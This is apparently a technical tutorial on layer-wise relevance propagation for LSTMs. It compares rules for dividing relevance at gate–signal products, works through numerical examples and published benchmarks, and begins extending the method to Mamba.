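The target logit starts with all the relevance, which the output layer divides among the coordinates of y_T. Line 1 covers the two operations in y_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t). The signal, tanh(c_t), receives all of y_t's relevance, and the tanh passes it to c_t unchanged. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) justifies passing relevance through a nonlinearity by analogy with income tax. Someone who earns 60% of their gross pay from one job can attribute 60% of their after-tax pay to it, even if the tax is not a flat rate.

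K_t is the relevance that c_t receives from the next cell state. Every cell state except the last contributes to both the output y_t and c_{t+1}, so it receives relevance from both, and it is easy to omit one by mistake. Lines 2 and 3 split the relevance of c_t between the two terms of the cell-state sum and assign each term's share to its signal, z_t or c_{t-1}. R(z_t) passes unchanged through the tanh of the cell input. Lines 4 and 5 then divide it among the current token, the previous output and the bias b_z, whose share is not propagated further. The loop repeats for the previous step, and summing R(x_t) over its coordinates gives the token's score.

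The loop uses the gates' values but not their weight matrices. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) describes this as treating each gate as a weight that changes from step to step.

The one-coordinate LSTM from the first section illustrates a single pass through the loop. It had an old state of 2.0, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a cell input of 0.6, which gave a new state of 2.1 and an output of 0.776. With an output weight of 1 and no output bias, the logit is also 0.776, and all of this relevance reaches the cell state. The new content supplied 0.3 of the 2.1 and receives 0.111, while the old state supplied 1.8 and receives 0.665. A cell input of 0.6 corresponds to u_t = 0.693. If the token contributed 0.5 to u_t, the previous output 0.3 and the bias −0.107, then the 0.111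 splits into 0.080, 0.048 and −0.017. The cell state at the previous step therefore starts with 0.665 + 0.048 = 0.713.

Stacked and bidirectional LSTMs each need an extra step. In a stack, such as the two-layer language model that Hao studied, the upper layer takes the lower layer's output in place of a token. The program therefore adds the relevance from line 4 of the upper layer to R(y_t) in the lower layer at the same time step. A bidirectional model has one LSTM that reads the text forwards and another that reads it backwards, and a linear layer takes both final outputs. The program runs a separate loop for each direction, starting from that direction's share of the logit. It then reverses the backward LSTM's scores to match the word order and adds them to the forward LSTM's scores.

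The modified gradient from the first section can replace the loop. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that treating one factor of a product as a constant is equivalent to signal-take-all. For an LSTM, this means detaching the three gates and the output-to-input ratio of each tanh:

```
i, f, o = i.detach(), f.detach(), o.detach()
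c = i * u * (tanh(u) / u).detach() + f * c_prev
y = o * c * (tanh(c) / c).detach()
```

Gradient×Input on this network gives the same scores as the loop with a stabiliser of zero. The implementation should set tanh(u)/u to 1 at u = 0. PyTorch's built-in LSTM doesn't expose its gates, so an implementer has to write out the recurrence. Small denominators are no longer a problem, because under signal-take-all a neuron's relevance is always its value times a finite gradient, and the small value in the denominator cancels.

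### Four rules for a product

Three other rules give the gate a share of the relevance. Yanzhuo Ding and colleagues used a proportional rule for machine translation in 2017. *RUDDER* (2018), a method for dividing a delayed reward among the actions that led to it, used the proportional and half rules. In 2019, Arras and colleagues compared these two rules with signal-take-all and an absolute-value version of the proportional rule. For a product p = g · s with relevance R_p, the rules are as follows.

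| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Shares of R_p = 1 if g = 0.5, s = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all (LRP-all) | 0 | R_p | 0 and 1 |
| Proportional (LRP-prop) | g / (g + s) · R_p | s / (g + s) · R_p | −5 and 6 |
| Absolute-value (LRP-abs) | abs(g) / (abs(g) + abs(s)) · R_p | abs(s) / (abs(g) + abs(s)) · R_p | 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Half (LRP-half) | 0.5 · R_p | 0.5 · R_p | 0.5 and 0.5 |

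All four rules conserve relevance at the product. The proportional rule is unstable because it divides by the sum of the gate and the signal. The gate is always positive and the signal is often negative, so the sum can be close to zero even when neither is small. Here the sum is −0.1, and each factor gets a share several times larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided.

The proportional and absolute-value rules also treat the product as a sum, although its two factors have no common scale. With a forget gate of 0.5 and an old state of 10, the gate gets 5% of the relevance. With an old state of 0.1, the gate gets 83%, even though it halves the old state in both cases.

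The published formulas are ambiguous about what g and s stand for. In their 2019 comparison, Arras and colleagues multiply g and s directly, so these are the values after the sigmoid and the tanh. The formulas in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* look the same, but there g and s are the sums before those functions. For the input gate of 0.5 and cell input of 0.6 in the example above, the gate's proportional share is 45% if it is computed from the values after the functions, but zero if it is computed from the sums, because a sigmoid equals 0.5 when its input is zero.

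Any rule that credits the gates needs extra lines in the loop. Each gate's relevance passes unchanged through its sigmoid, and the epsilon rule then divides it among the current token, the previous output and the gate's bias. Under all three rules, these shares can become very large when a gate is near 0.5, because its sum before the sigmoid is then near zero, as described in the first section.

### The case for giving the signal everything

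Signal-take-all clearly outperformed the other rules on standard LSTMs in the 2019 comparison. Another argument for it is that gates are meant to control the flow of information rather than to be information themselves. Arras and colleagues added in 2017 that the rule only seems to ignore the gate's value, because that value has already affected how much relevance the product receives. In the example above, the new content supplied 0.3 of a cell state of 2.1, or 14%. With the input gate at 0.25 instead of 0.5, it would have supplied 0.15 of 1.95, or 8%.

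This reply explains how a gate affects the signal's score, but not why the tokens that opened or closed the gate should get no relevance. The argument from purpose also relies on what gates were designed to do, and training may make them do something else. Arras and colleagues suspected that the LSTM in some of their own arithmetic models was storing the input numbers in its gates.

The distinction between gate and signal is even less clear outside the LSTM. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) uses an attention mechanism that multiplies a signal branch by a gate branch to compute each image's weight. Because both branches contribute to the weight, the paper rejects signal-take-all and proposes a rule that gives relevance to both. It also rejects the absolute-value rule, on the grounds that the sums before the activation functions are unbounded,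 so their sizes don't reflect the two contributions. By contrast, *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) cites signal-take-all as an example rule for products with a sigmoid-activated attention factor, where it gives the attention neurons no relevance.

A more formal argument comes from deep Taylor decomposition, a framework that treats the relevance of a neuron as a function of the inputs below it. It expands this function around a root, meaning a point where the function is zero, and takes each input's first-order term as its share. Let u_g be the sum inside the gate's sigmoid and u_s the sum inside the signal's tanh. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues model the relevance of the product as

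```
R(u_g, u_s) = σ(u_g) · tanh(u_s) · k
```

where the constant k makes the model match the actual relevance at the current input. Since a sigmoid never reaches zero, R is zero only where u_s is zero. The nearest root therefore leaves u_g as it is and sets u_s to zero, and the first-order terms are

```
gate:     σ′(u_g) · tanh(0) · (u_g − u_g) · k  =  0
signal:   σ(u_g) · tanh′(0) · (u_s − 0) · k    =  σ(u_g) · u_s · k
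```

The gate's term would also be zero at any other root, because it contains the factor tanh(0). If the signal used the identity function or an active ReLU instead of tanh, its term would equal the whole relevance and the expansion would be exact.

With a tanh, the signal's term contains u_s where the relevance contains tanh(u_s). The two differ by only 0.3% at u_s = 0.1, but at u_s = 2 the term is 2.07 times the available relevance. The argument therefore supports giving the gate nothing, but it doesn't yield the signal's exact share when the tanh is saturated. Signal-take-all gives the signal the available amount. The mismatch between u_s and tanh(u_s) affects the input-gate and output-gate products, but not the forget-gate product, where the signal is the old cell state itself.

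The conclusion also depends on measuring distance by the sums inside the activation functions. A gate with a value of 0.05 is almost closed, but its sum would have to fall to minus infinity to close it fully. If we measured distance by the gate's value instead, the nearest point with zero output would often be the one where the gate is closed, and the gate would get the relevance. The argument also fails if both factors use sigmoids, because their product is never zero. Arras and colleagues suggest a different rule for LSTMs modified in this way.

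### How much an early token receives

Signal-take-all gives a simple formula for the share of an early token if relevance travels only along the cell state. Let k = R(c_T)/c_T be the relevance per unit of the last cell state. Line 2 gives the last token's content i_T z_T · k, and line 3 gives the previous cell state f_T c_{T-1} · k. The relevance per unit of c_{T-1} is therefore f_T · k, and every further step back multiplies it by one more forget gate. The content that step τ wrote to the cell receives

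```
R_τ = (f_{τ+1} · f_{τ+2} ··· f_T) · i_τ z_τ · k
```

For example, suppose three tokens add gated inputs of 0.8, −0.2 and 0.4 to a cell state that starts at zero. The forget gate is 0.9 at the second step and 0.5 at the third, so the cell state goes from 0.8 to 0.52 and then to 0.66.

| Token | Gated input | Later forget gates | Share of the final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.36 |
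| 2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.4 | none | 0.40 |

The shares sum to 0.66. If the output gate is 0.8 and the output weight is 1, the logit is 0.8 × tanh(0.66) = 0.463. The shares shrink proportionally, giving scores of 0.25, −0.07 and 0.28.

These scores accurately show how much of the final state's content came from each token, but they can misstate each token's effect on that state. Suppose the third token lowered the last forget gate to 0.5, and the gate would otherwise have stayed at 1. Without that token, the state would have remained at 0.52, so the token raised it by only 0.14. Its share is still 0.40, because the 0.26 that it erased reduces the shares of the first two tokens instead of its own.

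In a standard LSTM, the formula gives only part of an early token's score. Each output y_{t-1} also feeds into the next cell input, so line 5 sends some relevance back by a second route that can bypass the forget gates. Arras and colleagues omit this route to simplify the analysis.

They also propose changing the LSTM so that the formula becomes exact and the relevance no longer fades. Their version fixes the forget gate at 1 and connects the cell input only to the current token. The input and output gates receive only earlier outputs, so each token's relevance has to come through its cell input. A scaled sigmoid replaces the tanh in the cell input, making every contribution to the cell positive so that none cancel. This network may need more memory cells to solve the same task, and explaining its predictions doesn't explain those of a standard LSTM that is already trained.

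### Choosing the stabiliser

The loop divides by c_t and u_t, so most implementations add ε · sign(denominator) to each denominator. Arras and colleagues used ε = 0.001, as did Poerner and colleagues. *XNAP* (Weinzierl, Zilker and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to a bidirectional LSTM that predicts the next activity in a business process, and gives 0.001 as an example value. For the proportional rule, Arras and colleagues tried seven values from 0.001 to 1 and found that 0.2 was the lowest that was numerically stable.

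This stability comes with a loss of relevance. In the example with a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.6, a stabiliser of 0.2 shrinks the shares from −5 and 6 to −1.67 and 2. They now sum to 0.33 instead of 1, so two thirds of the relevance is lost.

A large stabiliser is riskier in a recurrent network than in a feed-forward one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used 0.1 at every layer of a ReLU network, where it damped neurons with small sums and gave smoother scores. In an LSTM, relevance travelling back to an early token is divided by a new stabilised denominator at every step, so the losses compound. If the cell state stays around 0.5, a stabiliser of 0.1 keeps 83% of the relevance per step and only 16% over ten steps, even with forget gates of 1. With a stabiliser of 0.001, 98% remains after ten steps. An oversized stabiliser can therefore make a model seem to rely on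 recent tokens when it does not.

The stabiliser's sign also matters. Some versions of the epsilon rule for ReLU networks, including the one in the geoscience paper, add a positive ε even when the denominator is negative. This is harmless for a hidden ReLU neuron, which is inactive when its sum is negative. But an LSTM's cell state can be negative, and adding a stabiliser of 0.1 to a state of −0.1 gives a denominator of zero. The sign function should return 1 at zero. NumPy's returns 0, so no stabiliser is added when the denominator is zero.

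### Choosing what to explain

The loop can start from any class. Arras and colleagues used the true class in their word-removal tests, but recommend the predicted class for understanding a single prediction. They found its explanations more helpful, and the model's confidence is highest for that class.

A single logit can still be a poor target, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A word that adds 3 to the logits of both classes gets a high score for either one, although it has no effect on the decision. Poerner and colleagues suspected that this explained some of LRP's weaker results on two-class reviews. Hao avoided the problem by explaining the difference between two logits. For example, to explain why a model continues "The keys on the table" with "are" rather than "is", we start the backward pass with the logit of "are" and the negated logit of "is" as relevance.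 The backward pass is linear in its starting relevance, so each word's score equals its score for "are" minus its score for "is".

*Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) propagates relevance through the layers of an LSTM cell in a similar way, but first divides the output relevance by its total. The resulting scores are fractions of 1, which makes them easier to compare across inputs but hides the size of the output.

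### Missing relevance and common mistakes

If the token scores don't sum to the logit, biases are the likely cause. Arras, Puri and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero to check the code, since the scores should then sum to the logit. Under signal-take-all with no stabiliser, only b_z and the output bias can absorb relevance, because the gate biases affect only values that the backward pass treats as constants. Hao's version of conservation includes the biases, so one can also record their shares and check the full total without changing the model. In the 2017 tests, dividing the bias shares among the inputs ranked words slightly worse than leaving them with the biases.

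The initial state can also absorb relevance. If c_0 and y_0 are zero, as in the 2017 model, they receive none, but a learned initial state or one carried over from an earlier passage of text does receive a share. Rules that assign relevance to the gates can also lose some at the first step. When the input gate takes only earlier outputs as input, as in the modified LSTM, its sum at that step is only its bias, so any relevance the gate receives cannot be passed to a token. Arras and colleagues observed a small loss of this kind.

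Padding needs similar care. Weinzierl and colleagues filled short sequences with zero vectors, which always get a relevance score of zero. But unless the model skips the padded steps, the biases still change the cell state at those steps and absorb relevance.

If the relevance sum is far from the logit, the program may also have used the ordinary gradient at products. Ancona and colleagues did this for an LSTM in their comparison of attribution methods and reported the result as LRP. This counts relevance twice and violates conservation, so Arras and colleagues consider those results inconclusive for recurrent networks. Automatic differentiation produces this error unless the program detaches the gates.

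A procedure can produce relevance scores with the correct sum and still be wrong. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) replaces the entire LSTM backward pass with a single formula that divides relevance among the input features in proportion to the absolute values of their weights. The paper describes the full procedure as beyond its scope. The formula conserves relevance but contains no activations, gates or time steps, so each hidden unit divides its relevance among the features in the same proportions for every input. Running the code on two sequences that contain the same tokens in a different order can expose such a shortcut, provided the model gives different outputs for them.

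## Testing the LSTM rules against known answers

All four product rules conserve relevance, so we can't use conservation to choose between them. A task whose correct scores are known in advance is a better test. Arras and colleagues built one from simple arithmetic for their 2019 comparison, and the networks are small enough to repeat the experiment on an ordinary computer.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

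Each input is a sequence of pairs. At two random positions, the first coordinate holds a number and the second is zero. At all other positions it is the other way round. The following sequence has relevant numbers of 0.9 and 0.6:

```
first coordinate    0     0     0.9   0     0     0.6   0
second coordinate   0.7   0.5   0     0.8   0.6   0     0.9
```

The network has to output the sum of the two relevant numbers, n_a + n_b, in one version of the task and their difference, n_a − n_b, in the other. It should ignore the rest, which are filler. Arras and colleagues left out separate marker tokens because it is unclear how much credit a marker should get.

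The LSTM has one memory cell, a linear output without a bias, and 17 parameters in total. The numbers to be added lie between 0.5 and 1 or between −1 and −0.5, and those to be subtracted lie between 0.5 and 1. The training set has 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps, the validation set has 2,500 of 11 or 12 steps, and the test set has 2,500 of 13 or 14 steps. Each network was trained with PyTorch's L-BFGS optimiser for 1,000 steps at an initial learning rate of 0.002. About half of the addition networks and a third of the subtraction networks reached a mean squared error below 0.0001 on the validation set. The comparison used 50 networks per task that met this threshold, and set the stabiliser to zero for every LRP rule.

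The table gives the correlation between each relevant number and its score, and the share of all absolute relevance that falls on the two relevant positions. All figures are percentages averaged over the 50 networks. A perfect method would have correlations of 100 and 100 on addition, 100 and −100 on subtraction, and a share of 100 on both tasks.

| Method | Addition: n_a | n_b | Share | Subtraction: n_a | n_b | Share |
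|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.95 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient×Input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| Half rule | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| Absolute-value rule | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
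| Proportional rule | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

Four methods pass the addition test, but only signal-take-all and Gradient×Input also pass the subtraction test. On subtraction, the proportional and absolute-value rules do no better than spreading relevance evenly, which would put 14% or 15% of it on two positions out of 13 or 14. For the five failing methods, the sum of the scores at the two relevant positions also missed the network's output, with a mean squared error of 0.04 to 0.05. Giving both positions a score of zero would have produced an error of about 0.042.

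### Why subtraction is harder

A network can add the two numbers without knowing their order. To subtract them, it has to treat the second number differently from the first, and an LSTM with one cell can do this only through its gates and its recurrent connection. A network built by hand shows one way. Its gates respond to which coordinate is non-zero, its output gate is fully open, and its weight w is small enough for the tanh functions to be almost linear:

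```
relevant number:   f_t = 0,  i_t = 1,   c_t = w·n_t − c_{t−1}
filler:            f_t = 1,  i_t = 0,   c_t = c_{t−1}
```

The first relevant number, n_a, sets the state to w·n_a. The second, n_b, reverses the sign of that state and adds w·n_b, which gives w·(n_b − n_a). An output weight of −1/w turns this into n_a − n_b. For n_a = 0.9 and n_b = 0.6, the output is 0.3.

Signal-take-all gives the correct scores of 0.9 and −0.6, because the network is linear once the gates are treated as constants. Gradient×Input gives nearly the same scores because the gates are almost fully open or closed, so their slopes are close to zero and the double counting at the products nearly disappears. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that Gradient×Input is reliable when gates are partly open.

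Occlusion handles the first number correctly. Without it the output is −0.6, so the score is 0.3 − (−0.6) = 0.9. Removing the second number leaves a pair of zeros, which never occurred in training. If the gates have no biases, both equal 0.5. The network then keeps half of the old state and adds half of its negative, so the state and the output become 0. The second number's score is therefore 0.3 instead of −0.6.

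Over many random sequences, a score of n_a − n_b correlates with n_b at −0.71, close to the average of −0.69 that Arras and colleagues measured. In the hand-built network, occluding a filler number also erases the state, so fillers can get large scores too, which fits the low share of 25.4% in the table. The trained networks may have learned other solutions, but Arras and colleagues give the same general explanation for the failure, which is that their networks had always received two relevant numbers and behaved unpredictably with only one.

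They suspect that saturated gates make contextual decomposition's linear approximations inaccurate. The method's results also varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points for the first number on subtraction. The three rules that assign relevance to gates probably fail because a filler keeps the forget gate open, and each rule gives the filler relevance for this at every step.

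That reward may not be a mistake. In the hand-built network, the filler keeps the gate open, and with a pair of zeros in its place the network would lose its state. Arras and colleagues count all relevance on fillers as an error, so they assume that holding a gate open deserves no credit. The correlations depend on this assumption too. If a rule gives half of the relevance to the forget gate at each step, one extra step can halve an early number's score. That is as large as the difference between the scores of 1 and 0.5, the extreme values in the subtraction task. The test is therefore strong evidence about methods meant to trace content, such as signal-take-all, but weaker evidence against giving gates credit in general.

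### Deleting words from film reviews

Real text has no known correct scores to compare against, so Arras and colleagues next tested whether deleting high-scoring words changed the model's accuracy. They used the five-class sentiment LSTM from the first section and the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words. They scored the words in each sentence once, with the true class as the target, and then deleted one, two or three words.

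If the model had classified a sentence correctly, they deleted the highest-scoring words first, which should lower the accuracy. If it had misclassified the sentence, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first. Those words should be evidence against the true class, so deleting them should raise the accuracy. The results are scaled so that deleting random words scores 0 and deleting words by probability occlusion scores 100. Probability occlusion scores a word by how much the predicted probability of the class falls when the word is set to zero.

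| Method | Correct sentences, highest scores deleted | Misclassified sentences, lowest scores deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Probability occlusion | 100 | 100 |
| Signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Logit occlusion | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient×Input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Proportional rule | 15 | 11 |
| Absolute-value rule | −1 | −1 |
| Half rule | −3 | 3 |

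Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it computes its scores in nearly the same way as the test evaluates them. Signal-take-all needs only a single backward pass and comes close to occlusion on correctly classified sentences. Standard deviations of up to 16 points in the first column make the order of the top four methods uncertain, but the gap between signal-take-all and the other product rules is far larger than these deviations. The half and absolute-value rules perform about as well as choosing words at random.

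On misclassified sentences, signal-take-all and logit occlusion have only half the effect of probability occlusion. According to Arras and colleagues, logit occlusion does worse because it ignores the scores of the other classes. This may also explain the result for signal-take-all, which started from a single logit too. The squared gradient does worse than random because it is never negative, so its lowest scores mark unimportant words such as "the" rather than words that count against the class.

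Occlusion and contextual decomposition do well here despite failing on subtraction. A film review often contains a few strongly positive or negative words, and a method can identify them without handling word order correctly. Gradient×Input passes on subtraction but reaches only 66 here. This may be because the sentiment model's gates are less saturated than those of the arithmetic networks.

### Mixed documents and verb agreement

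Deleting words can leave a sentence ungrammatical, so the model may be reacting partly to the broken grammar. Poerner and colleagues avoided this with two tests that keep sentences intact. In the first, they shuffled the sentences of a test set, joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents, and had the model classify each document. If the model predicts "electronics", the word with the highest score should be in a sentence from an electronics post. They used Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, with two classes, and newsgroup posts, with 20 classes.

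The second test uses English sentences from Wikipedia, cut off just before the verb. An LSTM predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural, and the subject should get the highest score. In "the link provided by the editor above", for example, the subject is "link", although "editor" is closer to the verb. When the model predicts the wrong number, the highest-scoring word should be a noun with the predicted number, since such a noun could explain the mistake.

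The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method's top word met these conditions for the LSTMs. The third column comes from a smaller set of newsgroup posts in which a person had marked the relevant words.

| Method | Yelp | Newsgroups | Marked words | Subject of the verb | Noun matching a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with signal-take-all | 91 | 79 | 74 | 86 | 52 |
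| Cell decomposition | 92 | 77 | 72 | 86 | 57 |
| Integrated Gradients | 85 | 60 | 21 | 78 | 46 |
| Gradient×Input | 81 | 59 | 14 | 73 | 46 |
| Occlusion of one word | 74 | 60 | 19 | 86 | 46 |
| LIMSSE | 93 | 83 | 76 | 67 | 55 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 6 | 27 | 12 |
| Last word before the verb | – | – | – | 66 | 25 |

Cell decomposition is an earlier relative of contextual decomposition. LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced, runs the model on 3,000 excerpts of at most six words from the text and fits a linear model to its outputs, so it cannot detect longer dependencies. This explains why it outperforms the other methods on documents, where short phrases are enough to identify the topic, but does poorly on verb agreement.

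Integrated Gradients, with a zero baseline and 50 steps, scored only one point higher than Gradient×Input on newsgroup documents. Poerner and colleagues had expected a larger gain because they had attributed the weak gradient results to saturated tanh functions. They suggest that the integral may need smaller steps. On a GRU, Integrated Gradients nearly matches LRP, with 81% against 82% on newsgroups and 90% for both methods on subjects, so its weakness in this benchmark is largely specific to LSTMs.

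The last row of the table shows that always choosing the word just before the verb finds the subject 66% of the time, so a method biased towards recent words can score well on this test. The length of the gradient vector, without multiplication by the input, did worse than this, at 63%. LRP scored 86%, so it must often have found subjects further back.

These tests have imperfect answers too. A positive review can contain a negative sentence. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" is good evidence for a plural verb, but the last two columns of the table count only nouns. The words that people mark can also differ from those the model uses. LRP marked the surname "Kolstad" as relevant, but the human annotator did not. The name appears 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a model may well have learned to associate it with electronics. Such errors in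 the answers affect all methods, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute percentages.

Signal-take-all was the only product rule in this benchmark. The results therefore support treating gates as constants, but we can't use them to judge how the half rule would have done. DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a baseline input, treated gates the same way and came within four points of LRP in every column.

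### Time series with known positions

Synthetic time series allow exact control over which inputs carry information. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated 70 such datasets for *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* by combining ten layouts of the informative values with seven kinds of background noise. Most sequences had 50 time steps, with 50 features per step. They reported results only for models with an accuracy above 95%, which avoids the problem in the 2019 experiments by Ismail and colleagues, where some of the LSTMs had not learned their task.

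The benchmark also improves on ordinary deletion, which sets high-scoring values to zero. Ismail and colleagues replaced these values with new draws from the background process, so the altered sequences still resembled the training data and a fall in accuracy was more likely to come from the lost information. They replaced values until the replaced ones accounted for a chosen percentage of the total saliency, because a few values often hold most of it.

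For the LSTM, none of the ten methods clearly beat a random ranking when judged by the loss of accuracy. They included Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and occlusion, but not LRP, so the result doesn't test the product rules. Across all architectures, the methods usually found the right time steps but failed to distinguish the informative features within a step. This failure matters much more for medical data, where each coordinate might be a different measurement, than for text, where a token's score is a sum over all coordinates of its embedding.

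Ismail and colleagues also compared the top-scoring values with the known informative ones. In most cases, the methods that caused the steepest loss of accuracy had the lowest precision and recall. The informative values were partly redundant, so a model could lose many of them and still classify correctly. A deletion test alone can therefore rank the wrong method highest, which is also a reason to be cautious about the word-deletion results.

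Their remedy first scores each time step by how much the whole saliency map changes when that step is set to zero. It then does the same for each feature and multiplies the two scores. With the plain gradient, for a convolutional network on one layout, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399. A version that takes less computation needs one saliency map per step and one per feature, or 100 maps for a sequence of this size.

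More recently, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, compared interpretation methods across clinical prediction tasks and architectures and concluded that several were too unreliable to trust. They also found that LIME, on which LIMSSE is based, took too much computation for clinical time series.

### When a gate carries the information

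Signal-take-all has performed best among the product rules on standard LSTMs, but Arras and colleagues found a task where it misses the most important event. In their Moneybag environment, an agent moves left or right along a line and can pick up a bag and some coins. It earns a reward only for coins it collects after the bag, and it receives that reward at the end of the episode. An LSTM takes the whole sequence as input and predicts the total reward. Each step has four binary features: whether the agent has the bag, whether it collects a coin, whether it moves left, and whether it moves right.

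The trained network stored the bag in its memory and used this information to open the input gate of a coin counter. The bag therefore affected the prediction only through a gate. Signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the bag. The proportional and half rules also gave relevance to the bag and the movements that led to it.

A simplified calculation shows the difference. Suppose the agent collects the bag and then three coins worth 1 each, and the gate is 1 with the bag and 0 without it. The prediction is 1 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 3. The scores below ignore relevance lost to biases and to the gate that admitted the bag to memory.

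| Method | Bag | Each coin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Half rule | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Here, the half rule gives the same result as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Signal-take-all correctly credits each coin with adding 1 to the counter. But someone who wants to know why the prediction was 3 and not 0 needs to know about the bag, so giving it a score of zero would mislead them.

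The half rule did no better than chance on film reviews, and it probably succeeds here because the Moneybag network has no forget gate. In a standard LSTM, the rule halves the remaining relevance at every step along the cell state. Without a forget gate, it divides relevance only where new content enters a cell, so an early event doesn't lose relevance with distance.

The evidence for this case is limited to scores for individual sequences in one small environment, with no measure of accuracy over many episodes. It still shows that a gate can contain information worth explaining.

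A second reason for caution is that signal-take-all gave worse results on the arithmetic task when Arras and colleagues gave the LSTM more memory cells. They report no figures, but suspect that the larger networks stored the numbers in their gates. They note that this can also happen with one cell if all the numbers in the addition task are positive. A gate's value cannot be negative, so it can represent positive numbers but not signed ones.

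For example, suppose a bias holds the cell input at 0.8 and the input gate rises with the number. The cell then receives 0.8 times the gate, so the gate alone determines how much the number adds to the total. Signal-take-all passes all the relevance to the cell input, where it goes to the bias, so the number scores zero. High relevance on the cell input's bias can therefore be a sign that the gates are carrying content.

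### RUDDER and LSTMs designed for explanation

The Moneybag task comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. A reward at the end of a long episode is hard to learn from because it doesn't show which actions earned it. *RUDDER* trains an LSTM to predict an episode's total reward, then gives each action a share of that prediction as an immediate reward. The paper proves that this redistribution leaves the best policies unchanged even if the shares are inaccurate, though errors can slow learning.

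*RUDDER* considers Integrated Gradients and LRP for computing the shares but prefers a simpler method. The LSTM predicts the total reward at every step, and each action receives the change in the prediction since the previous step. In the Moneybag task, picking up the bag should raise the predicted reward at once, so that action gets credit whether the network stores the pickup in a gate or a signal. These changes add up to the final prediction minus the starting value. Integrated Gradients and LRP both use information from later in the episode, so the same action in the same situation can receive different rewards, which makes learning noisier.

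All the reported experiments used these differences of predictions, so the good results of *RUDDER* are not evidence for any LRP rule. The approach requires a network that makes sensible predictions from incomplete sequences, which a classifier trained only on whole sentences may not do. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) implements the approach with a 16-unit LSTM that has no forget gate or output gate.

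The redesigned LSTM in the previous section fixed the forget gate at 1. Both *RUDDER* and Arras and colleagues include a version that also removes the output gate, which can hide information from a token in the cell state until a later token opens the gate.

As a side effect, the positive cell input in the redesign makes the state grow with every token. The designers counter this drift with negative biases. For example, with the input gate open, a cell input of 2σ(b_z) adds 1 at every step if b_z is 0, but only 0.013 if b_z is −5.

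The redesign also disconnects the gates from the current token. The Moneybag network had this design, and signal-take-all still missed the bag. Even without the direct connection, a token can pass information through a gate by writing to one memory cell whose output controls another cell's gate. *RUDDER* warns that using gates without giving them relevance may lead to inconsistencies.

The most radical version of the redesign has no gates, so it needs no product rule. Its state is a sum of one term per token, each depending only on that token. The order of the tokens therefore makes no difference, so the network can't learn the subtraction task unless the input also encodes position.

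### Finding where the network keeps its information

The right product rule depends on where the trained network keeps its information. If the gates only select and the signals carry the content, as in the hand-built subtraction network, signal-take-all is accurate. If a token acts through a gate, as the bag does, a rule that assigns no relevance to the gate will miss that token's contribution. An LSTM can learn either arrangement, so the architecture alone doesn't determine which rule to use.

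A simple experiment can help distinguish the two cases. First run the network on the original input and record all gate values. Then replace one token and run the network both normally and with the gates fixed at their recorded values. If the output changes by a similar amount in both runs, the token acts mainly through the signals. If the output changes only when the gates are free to change, the token acts through a gate.

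In the simplified Moneybag example, removing the bag lowers the prediction from 3 to 0 when the gates can change, but leaves it at 3 when they are fixed. In the hand-built subtraction network, removing the second number with fixed gates changes the output from 0.3 to 0.9, which gives the correct score of −0.6. Ordinary occlusion missed this score because the gates reacted to the unfamiliar input. The normal and fixed-gate runs can therefore also differ because the replacement is unfamiliar, so a real token is a better replacement than a vector of zeros.

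## Propagating relevance through Mamba and restoring conservation

The backward loop for an LSTM doesn't carry over directly to Mamba, where the products sit in different places. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues started from Gradient×Input and checked whether each component of the Mamba block conserves relevance. The SiLU activation, the selective scan and the gate at the end of the block do not. At each of these, the relevance passed down equals the relevance received from above plus an excess term. Treating certain quantities as constants in the backward pass removes this excess. The resulting method, MambaLRP, leaves the model's weights and predictions unchanged.

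In the derivations below, f is the logit to be explained, and R(a) = a · ∂f/∂a is the relevance of a quantity a, summed over its coordinates if a is a vector.

### The SiLU activation

For y = x · σ(x), the product rule for derivatives gives

```
R(x) = x · ∂f/∂y · (σ(x) + x σ′(x))
     = R(y) + ∂f/∂y · σ′(x) x²
```

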